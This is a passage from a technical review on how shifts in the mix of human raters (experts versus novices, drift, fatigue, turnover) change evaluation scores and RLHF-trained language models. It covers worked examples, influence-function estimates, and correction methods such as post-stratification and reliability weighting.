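Both rows are correct. A developer who reports such a split should say which order it uses, or average the two.

### Agreement rates and staff records

Agreement between raters is easy to monitor, and it can reveal a change that hiring didn't cause. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had the same three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral and so on. Agreement, measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Agreement across all batches was 0.76, which hides the decline and would count as excellent by a common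 convention.

Since nobody joined or left, the cause must lie in the students' judging or in the tweets. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that agreement was almost unrelated to a tweet's length or to how clearly it was in Setswana. Working speed didn't explain the decline, because the students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement held steady. But two of the three gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which suggests less careful work.

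Timing was the strongest predictor of agreement. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. The reason is unclear. The long gaps came mostly in the later batches, so tiredness or exam pressure may explain the lower agreement. Students who worked through a list at the same time may also have been sitting together and talking.

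A small number of people can also pull agreement down. In *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, two batches of crowd labels had agreement of 0.75 and 0.71, when the researchers expected about 0.80. They found that several prolific workers weren't reading the posts. After they removed those workers and collected new labels, agreement rose to 0.87 and 0.91. Some of that increase was bound to happen, because they scored workers by how often each one matched the majority of the other seven. The same filter would remove a lone expert in a pool of novices who share a mistake.

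Agreement can also stay perfectly flat while the mix changes. Take an item on which every expert picks A and every novice picks B. Two random raters agree if they come from the same group, so

agreement = (expert share)² + (novice share)²

With 20% experts, agreement is 0.04 + 0.64 = 68%. With 80% experts, it is also 68%, but the majority answer has switched from B to A.

Staff records would show when raters joined and left, and an analyst could line up those dates with a jump in the scores. The records should also include removals for quality control, because these change the pool of raters. The project behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected people's preferences between AI responses, removed more than 350 annotators who had failed several checks. Staff records won't show, however, that a physicist now gets mostly medical prompts, or that a rater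 has begun pasting in a chatbot's answers. Two of the practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* said they struggled to prevent such use of AI.

### A rater that never changes

A study can also have one rater judge all the material, which is the reverse of using anchors, where different raters judge the same material. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) applies this method to peer review at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. It covers 32,638 submissions from 2018 to 2025, with 124,615 human reviews and 81,850 machine reviews. Another team generated the machine reviews between February and April 2025, using one family of models and one prompt. The human reviews therefore span eight years, while the machine judged every year's papers by the same standard.

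Zheng asked how much reviewers reward long words that aren't technical terms. The weights in the table come from a separate regression for each year. A weight of +0.142 means that an abstract one standard deviation above that year's average for such words scored 0.142 standard deviations higher, after adjusting for its length, jargon and variation in sentence length.

| Reviewer | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
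|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | +0.142 | +0.018 | +0.080 | +0.015 | −0.015 |
| Machine | +0.080 | +0.101 | +0.113 | +0.071 | +0.082 |

The human weight could have fallen because the papers changed. Long words did become more common, especially after 2023. But if the papers were the whole explanation, the machine's weight should have fallen as well. Zheng therefore uses difference-in-differences, with the machine as the comparison group. From 2018 to 2025 this gives

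(−0.015 − 0.142) − (0.082 − 0.080) = −0.157 − 0.002 = −0.159

Zheng's main estimate, which uses all eight years, is smaller. The human weight fell by 0.010 a year relative to the machine's (standard error 0.0035), or about 0.07 over seven years. The calculation from the end points gives a larger fall because the human weight for 2018, which is based on only 922 papers, is unusually high.

The subtraction gives the size of the shift in reviewers' standards only if changes in the papers move the human and machine weights by the same amount. Zheng makes a weaker assumption, that these changes don't move the two weights in opposite directions. If they lowered the human weight by 0.10 and the machine weight by 0.02, the subtraction would show a change of −0.08 even if the reviewers' standards had stayed the same.

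To test the assumption, Zheng ran the same analysis on 40 lists of random, moderately common words. If human weights on vocabulary were shrinking in general, the decline should appear in these lists too. Their estimates averaged −0.0005 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.0033, and none was as large as the estimate for long words. Shuffling the year labels 30 times also produced no estimate that large. The gap between human and machine showed no clear trend for variation in sentence length, so reviewers had not stopped responding to style in general.

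These checks make a general artefact unlikely, but they leave open an explanation specific to long words. If writers of weak papers began using AI to add impressive vocabulary, human reviewers who noticed the weak ideas would give those papers low scores. The human weight on long words would then fall even if the reviewers' standards stayed the same. A machine worse at detecting weak ideas would show no such fall. Random words would not reveal this, because nobody adds them to impress reviewers.

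Even if the human side did change, the study can't show whether individual reviewers changed their minds, because it doesn't follow anyone from year to year. The number of submissions in its data grew from 935 in 2018 to 11,667 in 2025, so the conference must have recruited many new reviewers. Zheng suggests that reviewers discounted elaborate prose once AI made it easy to produce. But the human weight had already fallen to +0.018 in 2020, well before ChatGPT, and it then partly recovered.

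A developer can copy the design by storing an open-weight model and its prompt, and having the model score each period's outputs. The developer also has to store the outputs exactly as the raters saw them. Zheng found that the available abstracts were often later revisions. In a sample, 12% of the 2018 abstracts and 72% of the 2021 abstracts had changed since submission. Using the submitted versions made the fall in the human weight slightly steeper.

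### How the same person changes

The usual many-facet Rasch model gives each rater one severity for a whole study. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, lets it vary over time:

severity this period = severity last period + a random step

The model estimates how much each rater's severity typically changes from one period to the next, which is close to zero for a steady rater. Linking the periods helps because each one contains few marks. In simulations with two raters per essay, linking reduced the typical error in a rater's severity from 0.40 to 0.28, on a scale where the students' abilities have a standard deviation of 1. The analyst still has to make a starting assumption about the size of the changes. If the assumed size is too small, the model smooths away real drift, and if it is too large, steady raters look erratic.

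Raters can also become better or worse at telling good from bad. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, October 2026) adds this to the Rasch model as a discrimination parameter that changes with the number of items already rated. It fits the model to data from 100 untrained people who each smelled ten odours at home and rated how pleasant, warm, familiar and edible they were. Average discrimination rose from about 0.86 on the first odour to 1.10 around the eighth or ninth, then fell to 1.05 on the tenth. For an odour one unit above the boundary between two neighbouring marks, the rise from 0.86 to 1.10 increases the chance of the higher mark from about 70% to 75%.

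The rise looks like learning. The dip at the end could be the start of fatigue, but it is small and ten odours are a short session. Because the experiment used several presentation orders, we can tell a rater who is improving from odours that are easier to judge, which we couldn't do with a pipeline that always sends the easy prompts first.

The model also lets a rater's severity depend on the previous item, as when a mediocre answer seems worse after an excellent one. The evidence for this effect was weak, since the margins of error included zero even for the raters with the largest estimated effects. Adding both kinds of order effect improved the model's fit score by about 14 points, compared with about 1,500 for letting raters react differently to particular odours and making a related adjustment for each quality rated.

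Distressing material may change raters in another way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, an audit framework dated September 2026, proposes that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that comfort and validate the user at once. If a fraction f of judgments come from people in that state, and the state moves their preference by δ, then

shift in the pool = f × δ

If f is 20% and δ is 15 points, the pool's average shifts by 3 points. Adding more raters won't reduce this shift, and correlated errors would make it harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their answers provide about as much information as those of 48 independent raters.

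These numbers are all illustrative. The framework includes no measurements of raters, and its cited evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation, with little from preference ranking. The planned pilot would compare responses from three versions of a language model, so it would test the measures of comforting language but not whether strain changes anyone's judgment.

Developers can estimate a rater's exposure to disturbing material from ordinary pipeline records, such as the share of disturbing prompts in the rater's recent work, the length of each session and the gaps between judgments. If distress carries over from safety work, a rater's preferences should depend on earlier assignments. Preferences should instead drift within a session, as disturbing prompts build up, if the distress comes from the preference task itself. The hypothesis that distress changes preferences loses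 support if they stay stable after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions. Randomizing the order of a rater's existing tasks would give a cleaner test without exposing anyone to more distressing material.

### Which comparison rules out which cause

A developer who has stored old outputs, old answers and rater codes can work through the causes in order:

1. **Old and new outputs, same raters.** Mix stored outputs from both periods and have the current raters judge them in the same week without seeing the dates. If the two sets score the same, a change in the outputs didn't cause the shift.
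2. **Same old outputs, old and new pools.** Compare the current pool's answers on the old outputs with those the earlier pool gave. If they match, the raters as a group didn't cause it, though opposite changes among them could cancel out.
3. **Same people, then and now.** If the pools differ, compare the raters who worked in both periods with their own earlier answers to the same items. If these match, changed minds are not the cause.
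4. **Leavers, stayers and newcomers.** Compare leavers with stayers on the old answers, and newcomers with stayers on the new ones. If neither pair differs, turnover is not the cause. The remaining possibility is that the same people now do different shares of the work.
5. **Start and end of a session.** If the stayers did change, compare their early and late answers, with the items in random order. If these match, tiredness within a session is not the cause.
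6. **Old and new instructions.** Give each version to a random half of the raters. If the halves agree, the new wording is not the cause, which leaves learning, exposure or a real change of standard.

The first two steps are worth running on a schedule, even when the average is steady. In the running example, the rise in the expert share could hide a good update by keeping the pool's win rate at 61%. In step 1, the autumn pool would give the updated model a win rate of 61% and the spring version 51%, so the update raised the win rate by ten points. In step 2, the spring version's win rate would fall from 61% with the spring pool to 51% with the autumn pool, so the change in raters lowered it by ten points.

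A match between two sets of answers rules out only changes larger than the margin of error. With 500 independent answers on each side, that margin is about six points, so a three-point shift like the one in the rater-state example could easily go undetected at every step.

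## How the rater mix passes into a trained model

Changing the share of experts among the raters can affect a trained model as well as a score. The effect depends on whether novices are only noisier than experts or judge by a different standard.

### When novices are only noisier

Suppose that output A is better than output B by one point of true reward. Both groups follow the true reward, but with different reliabilities β. Experts with β = 2 choose A 88% of the time, and novices with β = 0.5 choose it 62% of the time. The pool therefore prefers A 67% of the time when the expert share is 20%, and 80% of the time when it is 70%. A single Bradley–Terry model converts these rates into leads:

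ln(0.674 / 0.326) ≈ 0.73

ln(0.803 / 0.197) ≈ 1.41

Neither lead describes any rater in the pool, since experts choose as if the lead were 2 and novices as if it were 0.5. Raj similarly argues that a reward model trained on pooled marks represents an average rater who matches no individual annotator.

The size of the lead matters because training also penalises drift from the starting model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give the usual objective as the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence, which measures that drift. This objective has a known best solution, which *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) uses to link reward-model training with direct preference optimization (DPO):

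P(output) ∝ P(output under the starting model) × e^(reward / λ)

If the starting model writes A and B equally often and λ is 0.5, the trained model writes A 81% of the time with the lead of 0.73 and 94% of the time with the lead of 1.41. Hiring experts therefore has the same effect as keeping the old raters and loosening the penalty by cutting λ almost in half.

A smaller lead can also slow training. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount. The bound grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks, in proportion to variance^(−1/3). The lead at a 20% expert share is about half the lead at 70%, so the variance is 3.7 times smaller and the bound is about 1.5 times higher.

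Many developers rescale rewards to a standard spread before this step, which removes most of the difference. Some remains because noise doesn't shrink all leads by the same proportion. At a 20% expert share, a true lead of 1 becomes 0.73, but a true lead of 3 becomes 1.76 rather than 2.19.

Real reward models may not follow the formula closely. The formula assumes that the model reproduces the pool's preference rate on each pair, but a real model is trained on only a few labels per pair and extrapolates from other pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models predicted about as large a reward gap between the two responses when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every annotator's label.

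The noise-only case also treats inconsistency as a trait of a group. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) tried to predict annotators' inconsistency from demographic, psychological and behavioural traits, and found effects too small to use for screening. A developer should therefore measure each group's β rather than assume a credential predicts it.

### Noise that reverses a ranking

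Extra noise doesn't change the order of the outputs if both groups judge the same pairs, but it may change it if the developer sends different pairs to different groups. Suppose outputs A, B and C have true rewards of 1.1, 1 and 0. Experts compare B with C, and novices compare A with C. The experts' choices put B ahead of C by 2 × 1 = 2, while the novices' choices put A ahead of C by only 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55. The fitted model therefore ranks B well above A, although every rater in the pool would be more likely to choose A over B.

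*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that such reversals can happen when raters pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, and gives a test for the problem. A single set of scores can fit all the comparisons exactly only if the log odds around every loop of comparisons add up to zero. If novices also compare A with B, their log odds are 0.05, and the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.05 + 2 − 0.55 = 1.5, so no single set of scores fits all three comparisons exactly. The test requires comparisons that close a loop, and many preference datasets have only one pair per prompt.

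### How much noise costs the finished model

Experiments with artificial label errors give a rough idea of how much adding novices harms the trained model. For the pair with a true lead of 1, replacing 30% of an all-expert pool with novices has the same effect on the preference rate as flipping 10% of the experts' labels at random, and replacing 80% has the same effect as flipping 27%.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used DPO to train language models on labels, some of which were randomly flipped, and compared them with a model trained on clean labels. A reward model judged the comparisons on 2,000 prompts. The win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped, where 50% would mean no harm. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) found smaller drops. As the share of flipped labels rose from zero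 to 40%, DPO's win rate fell from 84.5% to 79.6% on one dataset and from 60.3% to 55.5% on another. These win rates were not measured against a model trained on clean labels, so the two papers' figures can't be compared directly.

Random flips probably do more harm than the mistakes of low-β novices, because the flips reverse easy comparisons as often as close ones, and a mistake on a close comparison does little harm.

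### The share at which the preferred answer flips

When groups have different standards, a change in the mix can reverse the direction of training. Treat the running example's rates as preferences between two answers to one prompt, one in the new model's style and one in the old model's. Experts prefer the new style 45% of the time and novices 65%. The pool is evenly split when

threshold share = (novice rate − 50%) / (novice rate − expert rate) = 15 / 20 = 75%

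The table shows what the ideal trained model would do if it started out using both styles equally often.

| Expert share | Pool prefers new style | Fitted lead | New style after training, λ = 0.5 | New style after training, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 0.45 | 71% | 99% |
| 70% | 51% | 0.04 | 52% | 60% |
| 75% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 49% | −0.04 | 48% | 40% |
| 100% | 45% | −0.20 | 40% | 12% |

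With the weaker penalty, moving from 70% to 80% experts changes the pool's preference by two points and the model's behaviour by twenty. Rescaling the rewards doesn't help, because it can't change which answer has the higher reward, and it can even make the flip sharper. GRPO, a common training algorithm, rescales rewards among the outputs for each prompt, so a lead of 0.04 can affect training about as much as a lead of 0.45.

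A threshold exists only if the two groups fall on opposite sides of 50%. If experts preferred the new style 55% of the time and novices 75%, no mix would reverse the result. The threshold also varies by prompt. On a medical question where experts favour the new style only 20% of the time and novices 65%, the threshold is an expert share of 15/45, or 33%. Raising the expert share from 20% to 70% would flip the model's answer to that question but not to the prompt in the table, a difference that an overall win rate would not show.

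With more than two answers, the threshold also depends on the other answers in the data. Suppose all experts rank three answers A, B, C, and all novices rank them B, C, A. At an expert share of 60%, most raters put A first. But A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 70%, because B beats C every time and A 40% of the time. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry fit to a mixed pool ranks answers by their average win rate, known in voting theory as the Borda count. The reward model therefore puts B first, and A overtakes it only when the expert share passes two thirds. Without C in the data, A would lead at any expert share above 50%.

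The review *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda winner as a compromise that no subgroup strongly objects to. It adds that real reward models only approximate the Borda rule, because they are trained on a sparse sample of comparisons and must generalise across prompts. An expert standard that novices dislike may therefore need support from much more than a bare majority of raters to influence the trained model.

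### Better labels and better models

Razin and colleagues prove that a more accurate reward model does not always yield a better language model. Even with a perfectly accurate reward model, the language model improves slowly if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs that the language model is likely to produce.

*EditScore* (2025) followed two sets of labels through to a trained model, though for image editing and with AI annotators. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 labelled the same data, and each set of labels was used to train a reward model, which was then used to train an image editor. GPT-5 was the more accurate annotator (75.5% against 70.5%), but the editor trained from GPT-4.1's labels scored slightly higher (6.375 against 6.292), and it also scored higher with GPT-5 as the judge. *EditScore* attributes this to the wider spread of GPT-4.1's scores, which fits the theory, although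 a difference of 0.08 could also be random variation between training runs.

The comparison can also depend on when training stops. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a purpose-trained reward model that reasons before judging raised a language model's rating to a peak of 803, but the rating fell to 501 by the last step. The language model trained with an off-the-shelf judge ended at 542, so a developer who checked only the final ratings would have preferred the off-the-shelf judge.

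### Retraining on resampled pools

The direct test is to train models on pools that differ only in their expert share. MultiPref is suitable, with two expert and two crowdworker labels on every comparison. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Give every comparison a random number between 0 and 1. To build a pool with expert share s, take one of the expert labels if the number is below s and one of the crowdworker labels otherwise. The prompts and outputs are then the same in every pool, and the 20% and 70% pools differ in the source of exactly those labels whose numbers lie between 0.2 and 0.7.
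2. Equalise the number of usable labels. Kaufmann and colleagues report that 26% of the annotations they kept are ties, which they drop, so the training set changes size slightly with the labels drawn. If one group ties more often, its pools will be smaller.
3. Train a reward model and then a language model on each pool, with the same starting weights, data order and λ. Repeat with several random seeds.
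4. Run the whole comparison with and without rescaled rewards, to separate a change in reward scale from a change in standard.
5. Train two further models on different draws of expert labels. The difference between them shows how much variation to expect when the expert share is the same.
6. Score each finished model throughout training, with expert and novice judges reported separately. A majority vote over all four MultiPref labels, the target Kaufmann and colleagues used, is itself a mixed pool.

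No published experiment appears to have varied the expert share in this way and measured the effect on a finished language model. The closest evidence comes from comparing demographic groups. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of chatbot responses on gender-related topics from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They did this for seven base models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

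| Contrast in raters | Quality scored | Difference between trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 (p = 0.010) |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 (p = 0.001) |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 (p = 0.002) |

These comparisons replace one group of raters entirely with another, so a partial change in the mix would probably have a smaller effect. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. The effects were also limited to the quality that the raters had judged. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no different in emotional awareness.

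Conservative and Black participants gave responses higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. This may be because lenient raters accept responses that stricter raters teach a model to avoid. If so, training on raters who give lower marks could produce a model that scores higher.

The design controls the number of ratings, but the two groups in each contrast often rated different prompt–response pairs, because each participant rated only five of the 1,761 pairs and a pair had about three raters on average. The groups differ in outlook, not expertise, so the study is better evidence that a trained model can retain a group's standard than of how large the effect of expertise would be.

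### Influence functions for groups of raters

Retraining needs a full run for every mix. Influence functions estimate the outcome from one trained model, by asking how the model would change if a label counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply them to reward models. For label i and any quantity f that the model determines,

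influence of i on f = −(gradient of f)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of label i's loss)

The last gradient gives the direction in which the label pulls the model's parameters. The inverse of H, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss), converts that pull into a change in the parameters. The gradient of f then converts the parameter change into a change in f, where f could be one answer's lead over another or the reward model's error on expert-labelled pairs.

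To raise the expert share from s to t, multiply the weight of each expert label by t/s and of each novice label by (1 − t)/(1 − s). Adding up the influences gives

change in f ≈ (t − s) × (average expert influence − average novice influence)

which has the same form as the composition identity. In the running example, with f as the new style's lead and an expert share of 20%, the average influences are −0.67 for expert labels and +0.17 for novice labels. The predicted change at a share of 70% is 0.5 × (−0.84) = −0.42, and refitting the model gives −0.41. If the two groups judged different prompts, the reweighting would change the mix of prompts too.

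That example has one parameter. Min and colleagues worked with Llama-3-8B. They trained only a small add-on to the model, but each gradient still had 42 million entries. They compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes and approximated H⁻¹ with a method called DataInf. For 100,000 labels, the compression took 11 hours and the influence calculation took 92 seconds.

Min and colleagues also simulated an expert, "Alice", who labels 432 pairs, and a non-expert, "Bob", who labels 8,218. Both see the same scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weight them differently. They adjusted Bob's weights based on how his labels affected the reward model's error on Alice's pairs. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, but the accuracy of the reward model trained on his labels rose by only 2.2%. A large improvement in labels can therefore produce only a small one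 in the reward model. In the simulation, Alice and Bob cannot disagree about the scores themselves, but real experts and novices may, for example about whether an answer is correct.

### Where the approximation breaks down

The derivation assumes a smooth, strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, and a model trained to that point. It also assumes a small change in the weights. Neural networks usually violate the first two conditions, and a jump from 20% to 70% experts violates the third.

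For simple models, the method handles large changes surprisingly well. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, retrained logistic regression models after removing groups of up to 25% of the training data. Predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, although the predictions usually understated the size of the effects. For groups made up of one crowdworker's examples, the correlations were 0.77 to 0.86. An analyst could rely on such estimates to identify which raters matter most, but not to measure how much they matter.

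Adding up individual influences also ignores overlap between labels. If 50 novices all reward length, removing one changes little because the other 49 still reward it, but removing all 50 may change a lot. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, found that the simple sum tracked the results of retraining well on an easy image task and hardly at all on harder ones. When they used the sum to choose training examples for Llama-3.1-8B, the model did worse on six of seven tasks than with randomly chosen examples. On grade-school mathematics it scored 19%, compared with 47% for random choice. Adding a term for pairs of examples raised the 19% to 53%.

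Results for individual examples in large models are mixed. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on data that included harmful examples, then tried to trace harmful answers back to those examples. With Llama 2, DataInf was right 92.5% of the time when half the data was harmful, but only 7.3% of the time when 8% was. Simply matching the model's internal representations was right about 98% of the time in both cases. Li and colleagues attribute the failures of influence functions to errors in approximating H⁻¹, incomplete training and, most fundamentally, the fact that parameters can change without changing behaviour. DataInf's poor accuracy when harmful examples were rare is worrying for rater pools, where experts may be a small minority.

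Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) were more positive about influence functions in *Under the Influence*. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contained a given fact or grammatical pattern, which showed whether the model had learned it from them. The examples that influence functions picked out were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern itself. They also note that the quantity being estimated is unstable, because retraining on the same data with different random choices can change a label's apparent effect.

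When a model is trained in two stages, an estimate of influence on the reward model also leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. With DPO, the labels train the language model directly, so the formula can apply to the finished model, though it has the same weaknesses there.

A developer can check the estimates by retraining on a few subsets of the training data. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the standard score, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across models trained on random subsets. For a question about raters, the subsets should differ in expert share, since random subsets would nearly all have the same mix. The developer should also compare the sizes of the predicted and actual changes, because the rank correlation can be perfect even when every prediction is half the true effect.

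## Correcting for the rater mix

A developer who finds that the share of expert raters has distorted a score or a trained model can collect new judgments from a better-chosen pool, but correcting the existing judgments is cheaper. The table compares the main correction methods.

| Correction | What it needs | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweight groups to a target mix (post-stratification) | The group behind each judgment, and a target mix | Each group's raters judge as they did in other pools | Precision |
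| Weight raters by reliability | Rater codes, with gold questions or overlap | Each item has one right answer | The influence of raters with unusual standards |
| Remove inconsistent raters | Repeated items | The people removed hold much the same views as those who stay | Judgments already paid for, and sometimes a new mix |
| Fit a model to each group and combine them | Many judgments from every group, and a rule for combining them | The groups capture the differences that matter | More data and more training |

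For graded marks, a developer can also subtract each reviewer's severity, but this doesn't remove differences in taste.

### Reweighting to a target mix

Post-stratification comes from survey research. Each judgment gets a weight that depends on its group:

weight = target share / share in the pool

Suppose the developer in the running example wants experts to count for 50%. In the spring, when they cast 20% of the votes, each expert vote gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 and each novice vote a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. In the autumn, when they cast 70%, the weights are 0.71 and 1.67. Either way, the new model's win rate is

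0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 65% = 55%

Reweighting removes the apparent fall from 61% to 51%. The same weights work in training, where they multiply each comparison's loss. In the earlier example with noisy novices, pools with 20% and 70% experts gave fitted leads of 0.73 and 1.41. After reweighting, both pools give 1.11.

The weighted average is less precise, because it leans heavily on a few votes. A standard approximation is

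effective sample = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For 1,000 spring votes, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (200 × 2.5² + 800 × 0.625²) = 640. The weighted result is about as precise as one from 640 unweighted votes, and the loss of precision grows quickly as experts become scarcer.

| Expert share of 1,000 votes | Weight of an expert vote | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.71 | 840 |
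| 20% | 2.5 | 640 |
| 5% | 10 | 190 |
| 1% | 50 | 40 |

In the spring pool, reweighting makes the estimate more accurate because it removes an error of six points while raising the standard error only from about 1.5 points to 2.0. It would make the estimate less accurate if the groups differed by only two points, roughly what Jha found when swapping expert labels for crowd labels. The unweighted average would then be only 0.6 points from the target, and reweighting would add more noise than the bias it removed. With 1,000 votes and a 20% expert share, reweighting to 50% improves accuracy only if the gap between the groups exceeds about four points.

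Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing altogether. If no experts worked in July, the developer could use their average from June, but only by assuming that the model didn't change between the two months. Whether it changed is usually what the developer wants to find out.

Post-stratification also fails, less visibly, when the members of a group change under the same name. Suppose the spring experts were cardiologists and the autumn experts are mostly dermatologists, who prefer the new model 55% of the time. The weighted win rate rises from 55% to 60% although the model is the same. Treating the two specialties as separate groups would reveal the problem, but dividing groups further leaves fewer votes in each. If experts get the harder prompts, the developer needs to reweight within each kind of prompt.

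### Copying judgments to match a population

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested post-stratification on training data. Their method, PAIR, copies judgments from under-represented groups until each group's share of the data matches its share of the target population.

They started with 3,000 tweets and, for each one, the fraction of 12 people who had called it offensive. From these fractions they simulated a population of raters, half lenient and half strict, whose chances of calling a tweet offensive were 5 to 30 percentage points below or above the original fraction, respectively. They then built four training sets.

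| Training set | Lenient judgments per tweet | Strict judgments per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, nine judgments | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, twelve judgments | 9 | 3 |
| PAIR | 6 | 3, each included twice |

Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each set. To measure calibration, they compared its predicted probability that a tweet was offensive with the original fraction of raters who said so. The PAIR model was about as well calibrated as the representative one, however much the two types of rater differed. The unbalanced models were less well calibrated, and their errors grew as the types differed more. All four models had similar F1 scores, a common measure of accuracy on yes-or-no labels, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference in calibration.

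The benefit was hard to assess for hate speech, which made up only 16.7% of the labels. PAIR improved neither calibration nor accuracy, and the representative model was the worst calibrated over much of the range. Eckman and colleagues attribute these results to the rarity of the label and the design of the simulation.

The scoring probably contributed too. If 5% of the original raters called a tweet hateful, shifting strict raters up by 20 points makes them call it hateful 25% of the time, but lenient raters can't shift down below zero. A balanced pool then averages 12.5%, while a pool that is two-thirds lenient averages 8.3%, which is closer to the 5% that counts as correct in the test. This problem doesn't arise for tweets that had split the original raters about evenly, and on those PAIR appeared to beat both unbalanced sets for hate speech as well.

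Because copying adds no new opinions, the 12 rows per tweet in the PAIR set are worth about eight independent judgments by the formula above, and error margins based on 12 would be too narrow. The simulation also favours PAIR, because rater type was the only systematic source of disagreement and the researchers knew everyone's type. With real people, the weights help only if the recorded traits relate to how they judge.

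### Weighting by reliability

Reliability weighting sets each rater's weight by their estimated accuracy and ignores group shares. The log-odds weights in the Dawid–Skene example were 2.20 for the expert and 0.41 for each novice. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) traces this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that it is the best way to combine independent votes when the raters' accuracies are known.

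Developers have to estimate those accuracies, and *Cheaper and Better* (2015) warns that the weights become overconfident when an estimate is close to 0 or 1. A rater who answers all 20 gold questions correctly would get an infinite weight, even though someone whose true accuracy is 90% has about a one in eight chance of doing that.

Reliability weighting also doesn't hold the mix steady. If the developer applies the weights 2.20 and 0.41 to the running example, experts account for 58% of the total weight in the spring and 93% in the autumn. Hiring alone lowers the new model's weighted win rate from 53% to 46%.

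The two kinds of weight can favor opposite groups. Suppose 80% of a consumer product's users are novices, and the developer wants to weight the autumn pool, which is 70% experts, to match them. Post-stratification makes each novice vote count as much as 9.3 expert votes, whereas reliability weighting makes each expert vote count as much as 5.4 novice votes. The developer has to choose between estimating what users prefer and finding the correct answer.

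This distinction is easy to blur in practice. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes quality scores that could favour experts on one task and raters from minority groups on subjective tasks. Both uses are defensible, but if a file stores only the final score, readers can't tell which one the developer intended. A clearer approach is to weight raters by reliability within each group and then rescale each group's total weight to its target share.

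Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, tried reliability weighting on MultiPref. They estimated the accuracy of its 227 raters with a Dawid–Skene model that allowed ties. They dropped the comparisons estimated to be ties and, in training, gave more weight to the remaining comparisons on which reliable raters agreed. When they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The win rate rose in ten of the 12 combinations of training method, model and dataset, and fell slightly in the other two.

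The method assumes that each comparison has one true preference. It classed 29% of comparisons as ties, up from 12% under a simple vote, so it trained on about a fifth fewer pairs. The examples of low-weight comparisons are creative writing and everyday advice, such as a question about keeping food warm that split the raters two against two. Giving these comparisons less weight makes sense for a developer who wants clear signals about quality, but it would discount the most informative comparisons for a developer who wants to know how tastes vary.

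Huang and colleagues also found that the lowest reliability scores mostly belonged to raters who had given very few labels, a group that would include newly hired experts.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Filtering gives some raters a weight of zero. If developers judge a pool by how well its raters agree, they have a reason to remove anyone who disagrees. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that removing these raters silences minority views on subjective tasks. Removing raters for contradicting themselves seems safer, since it shouldn't depend on which views they hold.

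In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that it can change the pool's views anyway. They used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues gave each rater an inconsistency score and simulated majority votes with five raters per prompt.

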